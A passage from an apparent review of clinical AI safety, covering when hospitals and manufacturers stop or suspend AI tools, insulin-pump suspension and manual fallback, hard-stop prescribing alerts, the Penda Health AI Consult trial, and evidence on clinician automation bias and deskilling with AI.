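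Another 14 patients started a session but are not among the 100. Twelve were left out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. The other two raised a concern during the conversation that the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health. Neither concern matched the reason on file for the appointment. Conversations may therefore have to end more often because a patient raises a topic outside the system's tested scope than because of any one of the four safety criteria.

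The arrangement is also expensive because each conversation needs its own physician to watch it. Brodeur and colleagues mention a cheaper design at the company Alan, where a physician must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes. This would let one doctor cover several patients, but a patient might act on bad advice before the rating arrives. The later appointment is not a complete safeguard either. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported having had no chance to read the AMIE transcript or summary beforehand. A clinician who has read neither may not know which mistaken ideas to correct.

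### Switching a tool off across a hospital

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a widely used model from the health-records company Epic Systems that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital's AI governing committee, which one of them chaired, made the decision because the model was giving spurious alerts. They attribute the alerts to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data that developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. COVID-19 had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

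*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, following nurses' complaints about too many alerts. Across 24 hospitals in four health systems, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of daily alerts rose by 43% over that period, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

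Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and these figures do not prove that it had declined. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The committee could still have had good reason to stop the alerts, because even correct ones can overwhelm a ward that has too few staff to respond. Neither publication reports how patients with sepsis fared while the alerts were off and staff relied on their own observation, so it is unknown whether the stop prevented more harm than it caused.

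Equally well-documented safety stops from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Hospitals do drop AI tools, but the published reasons tend to be commercial or practical. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that American health systems are abandoning products that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant, including a set of AI fall cameras. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that safety stops are rarely needed, because a hospital may switch off a tool without publishing anything or may not notice that the tool is failing.

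### How hospitals detect drift, and who decides

Drift is a decline in a system's performance as patients, equipment or clinical practice change. The surest way to detect it is to compare the system's outputs with what later happened to patients, but for cancer screening that can take years. Hospitals therefore also watch for earlier signs. They can check the inputs, since a new scanner or laboratory test may change the data the system receives. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical AI, starts from the hypothesis that missing or late data can warn of declining performance. Hospitals can also count outputs, such as alerts per day.

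Finlayson and colleagues divide the work between clinicians, who report outputs that conflict with their judgement, and a governance committee, which monitors the statistics and decides what to do. At Michigan, the nurses' complaints were an essential signal, but an automatic threshold might have prompted a review sooner. In the data from the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert reached 15% in the third week after the first COVID-19 case, about a week before Michigan acted. However, a 15% threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, and a low threshold would also trigger reviews during an ordinary winter surge.

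The review *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments define warning and stop thresholds in advance. Crossing a threshold should lead to an investigation, or to temporary suspension if patients are at risk. After a relevant change, the department should retest the system where necessary before restarting it, and should have a plan for returning to an earlier version. It can retest the system by running it silently, calculating results without showing them to clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues suggest doing this before a model enters a new setting, and it would also suit a restart.

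Retraining can be an alternative to stopping when a model drifts. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes research on 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals, in which shifts in the data degraded a model and retraining restored its performance. But the manufacturer normally has to retrain a device that a hospital has bought, so the hospital may still need to suspend the device while it waits.

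Thresholds are of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on them. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* describes unclear ownership of monitoring, and the review *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions use AI without a sustainable monitoring framework. European hospitals will have to assign this responsibility before Article 26 of the EU AI Act obliges them to suspend risky systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations under the Act. A hospital could start by naming one person who may switch a tool off at night or on weekends without waiting for a committee meeting.

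### When the manufacturer acts

A hospital can stop only its own copy of a product, so the manufacturer has to act to protect patients elsewhere. The MDR requires the manufacturer to send users a field safety notice that names the affected versions, the risk and the steps to take. The remedy may be an update, or a withdrawal or recall if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem.

The remedy can also be narrower than shutting down the whole system. In an example from Shojaei and colleagues, the prostate software misses more cancers under one scanner setting. Hospitals switch off automatic clearance for that setting only, and radiologists read those scans until an update arrives. The software keeps working on all other scans, so patients lose less of its benefit.

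Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and finding and fixing the cause may take much longer. A hospital with reason to suspect danger shouldn't wait for the fix before acting. Shojaei and colleagues advise radiology teams against local fixes during an investigation, because investigators need the evidence intact. The hospital can follow that advice and still protect patients by suspending use while leaving the software and its logs unchanged.

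Recalls of AI devices are not rare. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) cites American research that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Some of these recalls may not have concerned the AI itself, but the figures are still a reason for a hospital to have its fallback ready from the first day of use.

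## When does interruption protect patients, and when does it harm them?

An interruption protects patients when it stops something harmful and leaves them with adequate care. It harms them when it withholds treatment they need, or when someone who is not ready has to take over a task. Insulin pumps provide examples of both.

### Pausing insulin when glucose is low

An automated insulin pump runs a control loop, adjusting each dose based on sensor readings that show how the body responded to earlier ones. In a hybrid system, the wearer still has to program the insulin for meals, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains.

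Low-glucose suspend stops a pump's insulin delivery for up to two hours when the sensor reading falls to a preset level. It works without the wearer's approval because a person with low glucose may be asleep or unconscious. According to the review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, glucose that stays low for two to four hours may cause seizures. The review says the main worry about the function is that a false low reading makes the pump withhold insulin the patient needs.

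Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested automatic insulin suspension in 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. The investigators randomly assigned 121 people to a pump with automatic suspension, initially set to trigger at 70 mg/dl (3.9 mmol/l), and 126 to a pump without it. Both groups wore the same type of glucose sensor for three months.

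| | With automatic suspension | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose episodes at night, per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average depth and duration of an episode (mg/dl × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| HbA1c at the start and end | 7.26%, 7.24% | 7.21%, 7.14% |
| Episodes of severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 4 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

The measure of the depth and duration of low glucose at night was 37.5% lower with suspension. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over about three months, hardly changed in either group. The difference between the groups was 0.05 percentage points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15), well inside the 0.4-point margin the investigators had set in advance. Suspension therefore reduced low glucose at night without a meaningful rise in average glucose.

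The figures for severe hypoglycaemia are weaker evidence. If suspension made no difference, all four episodes would still fall in the control group by chance about 7% of the time. In one of the four, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dl, so a pump set to suspend at 70 mg/dl would not have paused.

Most pauses in insulin delivery were short. The median at night was 12 minutes, and only a fifth lasted the full two hours. When full-length night pauses ended, glucose averaged 93 mg/dl, and a third of the readings were still below 70. A pause takes time to have an effect because insulin from earlier doses is still working. Two hours after delivery resumed, the average was 169 mg/dl, and 26% of readings were above 200, which is high but not in itself an emergency. Some patients may have eaten by then, which would also raise their glucose.

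The sensor had an average error of 13.6%, so a true glucose of 80 mg/dl could easily read as 69 and trigger a needless pause. Bergenstal and colleagues could not count false triggers because they had no second measurement to check the sensor against. The stable HbA1c suggests that false triggers did little harm overall, although an average may not show harm to one patient on a single night.

Medtronic, which makes the pump, funded the trial and helped collect and analyse the data. Participants knew which pump they had. The results also come from people prone to low glucose at night, who had the most to gain.

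Later pumps pause insulin before glucose is low. The case report *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes* describes a system that pauses insulin when it predicts a glucose reading below 80 mg/dl within 30 minutes. The system resumes delivery as soon as the trend reverses.

### When automation hands control back

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, released in 2016, was the first hybrid closed-loop system on the market. In auto mode, it adjusted background insulin every five minutes. *Current Diabetes Technology* explains that users had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-stick blood test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. A user who skipped a test could lose automatic control and have to manage the pump by hand.

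The fallback to manual mode was reasonable because users still received background insulin and the pump could still pause when it predicted low glucose. But users had to take over work the system had been doing, and the alarms could come at any hour. The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that excessive alarms, some of them due to inaccurate sensors, disturbed users' sleep and social lives.

Many users of automated insulin delivery stopped using it. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that only about half of the children and young adults in one study still used auto mode after six months, and that 30% had stopped using the system altogether. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* cites a one-year study in which 33% of users stopped using the closed loop. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop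 insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports a lower rate in another group, where nearly a fifth stopped.

People stopped using automated insulin delivery systems mainly because of sensor error alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibration and finger-stick tests. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* also lists insurance and supply problems, discomfort from wearing the device, and unmet expectations, so interruptions explain only some of the decisions to stop.

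People who kept the automation running had better glucose control. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) found that more time in auto mode was associated with better HbA1c. The medical news site the limbic reports a similar pattern among 276 users. Those aged 60 and over used automation 85% of the time and were in the target glucose range 74% of the time, while those under 18 used it 71% of the time and were in range 61% of the time. But people who manage their diabetes carefully may both keep automation running and have better glucose control for other reasons. None of these studies randomly assigned users to more or fewer exits from automation, so they cannot show how much harm the exits caused.

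Newer systems require less from the user. The FLAIR trial compared the 670G with its successor, the 780G, in adolescents and young adults. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, users of the 780G spent more time in the target range and received fewer alerts, with a similar amount of low glucose. This suggests that some of the 670G's alerts did little to prevent lows, although the algorithm had also changed.

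Users also stay with newer systems for longer. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that people using four newer systems, including the 780G, spent a median of over 80% of their time in closed loop. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* followed 111 young users, whose time in range rose from 66.9% to 76.0%, or about two hours a day, when they switched from manual to automatic mode. The gain held for up to two years, though only 46 of them had completed two years of follow-up.

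*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* examined an open-source system. Within six months, 3% of participants told the investigators that they had stopped using it. Another 11% stopped sending data and may also have stopped using it.

### Fallback modes and handover in the FDA's guidance

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps, ventilators that control oxygen levels, and systems that adjust drug infusions to a patient's blood pressure. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA did not write them specifically for machine learning.

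The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The definition doesn't cover what people then do for the patient. The FDA recommends that manufacturers designing a fallback mode study how patients respond to the treatment and how much that response varies. It adds that a safe choice for one patient group or setting may not suit another. For example, a ventilator that loses its oxygen reading could hold the last setting. That may be fine for a stable patient with a nurse nearby, but not for a patient whose lungs are failing during an ambulance transfer.

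A person taking over from an automated device needs to know what has been happening. In the guidance, "exit criteria" are the information the device gives the user when an automated mode is ending, such as the patient's condition, the device's status and the treatment delivered. A nurse who heard only an alarm would know that automatic control of a blood-pressure drug had ended, but not how much of the drug the patient had received or whether the dose had been rising.

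Even with good information, a user may not be ready to take over from a device. The FDA warns that users can lose situational awareness, knowing less about the patient or the device, when the device makes and carries out the decisions. A nurse who adjusts a drug by hand sees how the patient responds to each change. If she takes over after a controller has made the changes for six hours, she has to work out that response while the patient's blood pressure may be falling.

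The guidance also names complacency, in which people who expect few errors monitor less vigilantly, and skill degradation, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise. A very reliable device can make both problems worse, because its users rarely see an error or have to take over.

### When the computer stops the doctor

Software can also interrupt the clinician. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) summarises a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. The trial tested an alert for orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding. The alert followed a fixed rule and used no AI.

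Doctors often ignore ordinary warnings, so Strom's team made this one hard to bypass. According to Penn Medicine, the health system where the trial took place, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, a step made deliberately inconvenient. HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* reports that clinicians had to call the pharmacy to do this.

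The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the new alert or to standard practice. Penn Medicine describes standard practice as an intervention by a pharmacist, while HCPLive describes it as a pop-up warning that clinicians could easily override.

The new near-block alert had a large effect on prescribing. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 111 of the 194 new alerts (57.2%), compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the control group. That is roughly 85 more dropped orders than the control group's rate would have produced.

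The alert also delayed treatment for four patients by up to three days, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics review board ended the trial after six months. The board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that a control group would be unethical.

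Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* In both accounts, patients received needed treatment late.

The alert delayed one treatment for about every 21 extra orders it stopped. That could be justified if it prevented several serious bleeds, but the trial measured prescribing, not bleeding. It also counted every dropped order as a desired response, even when the patient needed both drugs. The team found the delays only because it monitored for unintended effects. Penn Medicine says that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. Its hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call about the order, so the decision goes to someone who can consider the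 individual patient.

Gentler prompts may avoid such delays. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024) describes a trial in 59 American hospitals. Clinicians in 29 of them received education, feedback and on-screen estimates of each patient's risk of a drug-resistant infection. Length of stay and days to intensive-care transfer did not change compared with routine practice (Gohil, 2024). Much of the other evidence on prescribing alerts is weak. In the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 2 of 13 randomised trials concealed the group assignments from the people enrolling participants.

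### Red alerts at Penda Health

AI Consult, a tool used at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, interrupts clinicians but lets them overrule it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the patient's record at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up marks a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can still leave the plan unchanged.

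From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Those with access handled 20,589 study visits, and those without handled 18,990. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The reviewing physicians rated written records, so part of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

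The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the numbers who answered puts the true rate between 1.1 percentage points lower and 0.1 points higher with the tool. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. The study therefore does not settle whether the tool benefits patients. Penda's reviews of adverse events found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

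Penda's team spent much of the development work deciding when to interrupt. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so the team relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. The team also considered checking each visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to take them back. The final version checks the record as soon as the clinician leaves a key field and returns an answer in under three seconds on average.

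Making clinicians acknowledge an alert did not necessarily make them act on it. In the first month at Penda, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was only slightly lower in the AI group than in the comparison group, where the software logged alerts without showing them. That share fell substantially after Penda introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

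The ranking is risky because it rewards clinicians for clearing a red alert even when the alert is wrong. Penda reviewed its red alerts and judged them generally good, so the risk may have been small there. A clinic with a less accurate tool could train its staff to follow bad advice. The study compared the whole package with no tool, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the pop-ups.

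### The four variables

The cases differ in how good the fallback is, how soon harm could occur, how accurate the trigger is, and how ready the person taking over is.

| Interruption | Fallback | Time to harm | Accuracy of the trigger | Readiness to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose suspend | Earlier insulin keeps working, and delivery restarts within two hours | Hours, both for low glucose and for lack of insulin | Average sensor error of 13.6% | Nobody has to act |
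| Return to manual mode on the 670G | Preset background insulin | Hours | Some alarms came from sensor errors | The wearer may be asleep or tired of alarms |
| Near-block on a drug order | The patient goes without one of the drugs | Depends on the illness; some patients needed treatment immediately | Right about the interaction, but not about every patient | The clinician must take an inconvenient extra step |
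| Red alert in AI Consult | The clinician's own plan | Little delay from the alert itself | Generally good after adjustment, in Penda's judgement | The clinician is already handling the visit |

An assessment of time to harm has to cover both continuing and stopping. Low glucose can cause seizures within two to four hours, while the risk of ketoacidosis begins to rise a few hours after insulin stops. A two-hour pause in insulin delivery is long enough to help with low glucose and short enough to limit the danger from missing insulin. In surgery by a highly autonomous robot, an example in the MDCG's guidance, a badly timed stop could leave no such safety margin.

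The near-block on drug orders had no comparable time limit. Waiting a few minutes for a pharmacist would have done most patients little harm, but the order stayed blocked until a clinician acted. A hospital could keep the block and require a pharmacist to review any blocked order within, say, 30 minutes. This would reduce the harm from mistaken alerts, although it would not make the alerts more accurate.

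A good fallback similarly makes an inaccurate trigger easier to tolerate. A needless insulin pause usually raises glucose somewhat for a few hours, so the pump can pause on doubtful readings. A false alarm that withholds an urgently needed antibiotic does far more harm, so that trigger has to be more selective. Frequent false alarms also wear down the people who must respond to them, as the 670G's users found, so a poor trigger can make them less ready to respond over time.

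None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others constant, so they do not show which factor matters most. Readiness may be the hardest to maintain, because it declines when the device works well. Manufacturers can sometimes avoid relying on it by designing a fallback that runs without help, as insulin pumps do at night. Where a person has to take over, staff need regular practice. In intensive care, that could mean nurses sometimes adjust a blood-pressure drug by hand even if the controller does it better. Those patients would lose some benefit, but the handover would be safer when the controller fails.

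## How reliably do clinicians catch an AI system's errors?

In experiments, clinicians miss many of an AI system's errors, even after training in how to judge AI output. Experience helps but does not always protect them. Most of this evidence comes from written cases or simulated systems, so how often clinicians miss errors in daily practice is much less certain.

### Flawed advice from a language model

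*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how physicians respond when ChatGPT gives them wrong diagnostic advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

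*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

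These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong answer. Half of the cases in the group given flawed advice came with correct advice, so if physicians did as well on those cases as the other group did, the loss on the remaining cases was about twice the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so it could not have misled the rest.

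The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap comes from losing good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice.

### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations as aneurysms (bulges in a vessel wall). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in only 23.3% with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only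 30 readings, and the results cover false alarms, not aneurysms that the AI missed.

An earlier experiment suggests that even experts can follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

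| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to more than half of the images that came with a wrong AI suggestion. However, the AI product in the study was fictitious, and radiologists may treat a real product differently once they have seen its mistakes. The table also compares wrong suggestions only with correct ones, so it does not show how much worse radiologists do with a wrong suggestion than with none.

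*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels. With so few residents, the true difference could be much smaller. The residents read written descriptions of the images rather than the images.

Clinicians in other specialties make similar errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. According to the review, nobody has yet run a comparable experiment during live ultrasound scanning.

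*Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of real patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians caught a larger share of the errors than in the mammography experiment, possibly because a doctor can check a heart tracing directly and quickly.

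### Why clinicians miss errors

One cause of missed errors is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians were more likely to defer to a language model's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement, especially when the model also gave an explanation.

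AI can also change where people look. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an experiment in which people watched videos of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when software marked possible growths. Someone who waits for the marks is likely to miss any growth that the software misses.

The FDA also warns in its guidance on closed-loop devices that low error rates can make users less vigilant. The experiments with ChatGPT and mammograms could not test this because, outside the mammography study's short opening run, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong. Clinicians might miss a larger share of errors with a more accurate product than in these experiments.

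Time pressure probably makes clinicians miss more errors, though these experiments did not measure its effect. The ChatGPT trial's entry on MedPath, a database of clinical trials, lists busy clinics, financial incentives to work fast and fatigue as possible causes of automation bias. But participants in that trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still missed errors, so giving clinicians more time may not be enough.

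Clinicians also need independent information to catch an error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can inspect a blood vessel that the AI has marked, but a ward nurse cannot recalculate an eCARTv5 score. If she examines the patient and he looks well, she still cannot tell whether the score is wrong or reflects an early sign of deterioration.

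Clinicians may also agree with an AI because they fear being blamed for overruling it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a clinician who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

### How often do clinicians reject correct advice?

When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists in the mammography experiment still gave a different one in about 18% to 20% of cases, depending on their experience. Neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can be hard to tell apart, so some of these mistaken overrides might not have changed a woman's care. But most of a good product's output is correct, so even a modest rejection rate can produce many mistaken overrides.

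A trial of diagnostic reasoning supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model helped 50 physicians diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it.

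Physicians who had the model therefore failed to use much of what it could offer. Some may never have asked the questions that would have produced good advice, so this does not necessarily mean that they rejected it.

Experienced clinicians may also dislike a tool that claims to improve their work. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied software that marks polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in more examinations when they used it, but experienced doctors did not. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this dislike, called algorithm aversion, as one explanation. They did not count how many correct marks the doctors ignored, so the experienced doctors may equally well have had little room to improve.

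### Do clinicians lose skill after using AI?

The loss of skill that the FDA warns about would also make clinicians worse at catching an AI system's errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four centres in Poland. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one cancer or adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

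The centres introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and it then came on automatically on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after the introduction. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

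The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The table compares this result with that of the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
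| Poland, experienced, adenomas or cancer | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result does not prove that AI caused the drop. The wider trial randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, but this study compared two periods, and other things changed between them.

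Workload rose during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, although they might change their habits.

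Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for recorded differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detection after AI exposure (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But they did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of patients. Zhou adds that the study lacked data on withdrawal time (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out), which can strongly affect detection.

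Chance may have exaggerated the drop as well. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, detection with AI should have at least matched the old rate. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Less careful inspection could have too, and that would support the concern about skill.

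The effect on patients is unclear too. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń's team said they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before the software was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The odds ratio for finding a polyp after removal, compared with before introduction, was 0.93 for experienced doctors (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for inexperienced ones (0.79 to 1.34). Both intervals exclude a loss as large as the main estimate from Poland, but a smaller loss remains possible.

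Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill could fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to detecting those. Among the inexperienced doctors, about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

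The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. In the study, detection rates without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. But the study covered three years, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors normally improve over such a long period, which makes the result hard to interpret.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that clinicians may shift their skills instead of simply losing them. A doctor who spends less effort searching each image could pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that clinicians need when AI is missing or wrong.

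### Which countermeasures work?

Of the countermeasures considered here, case-specific warnings have the most direct evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up to the ChatGPT trial, with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

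The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. It also had no group with error-free advice, so it does not repeat the first trial's comparison or show how much of the harm the warnings prevented. If the rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a physician more confident in a wrong answer.

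Some experimental evidence supports having clinicians read a case before they see the AI's output. The Columbia article reports more deference when the AI's suggestion came first, which implies that judging the case independently first reduces deference. However, less deference helps only when the AI is wrong, and it could also lead clinicians to reject correct advice more often.

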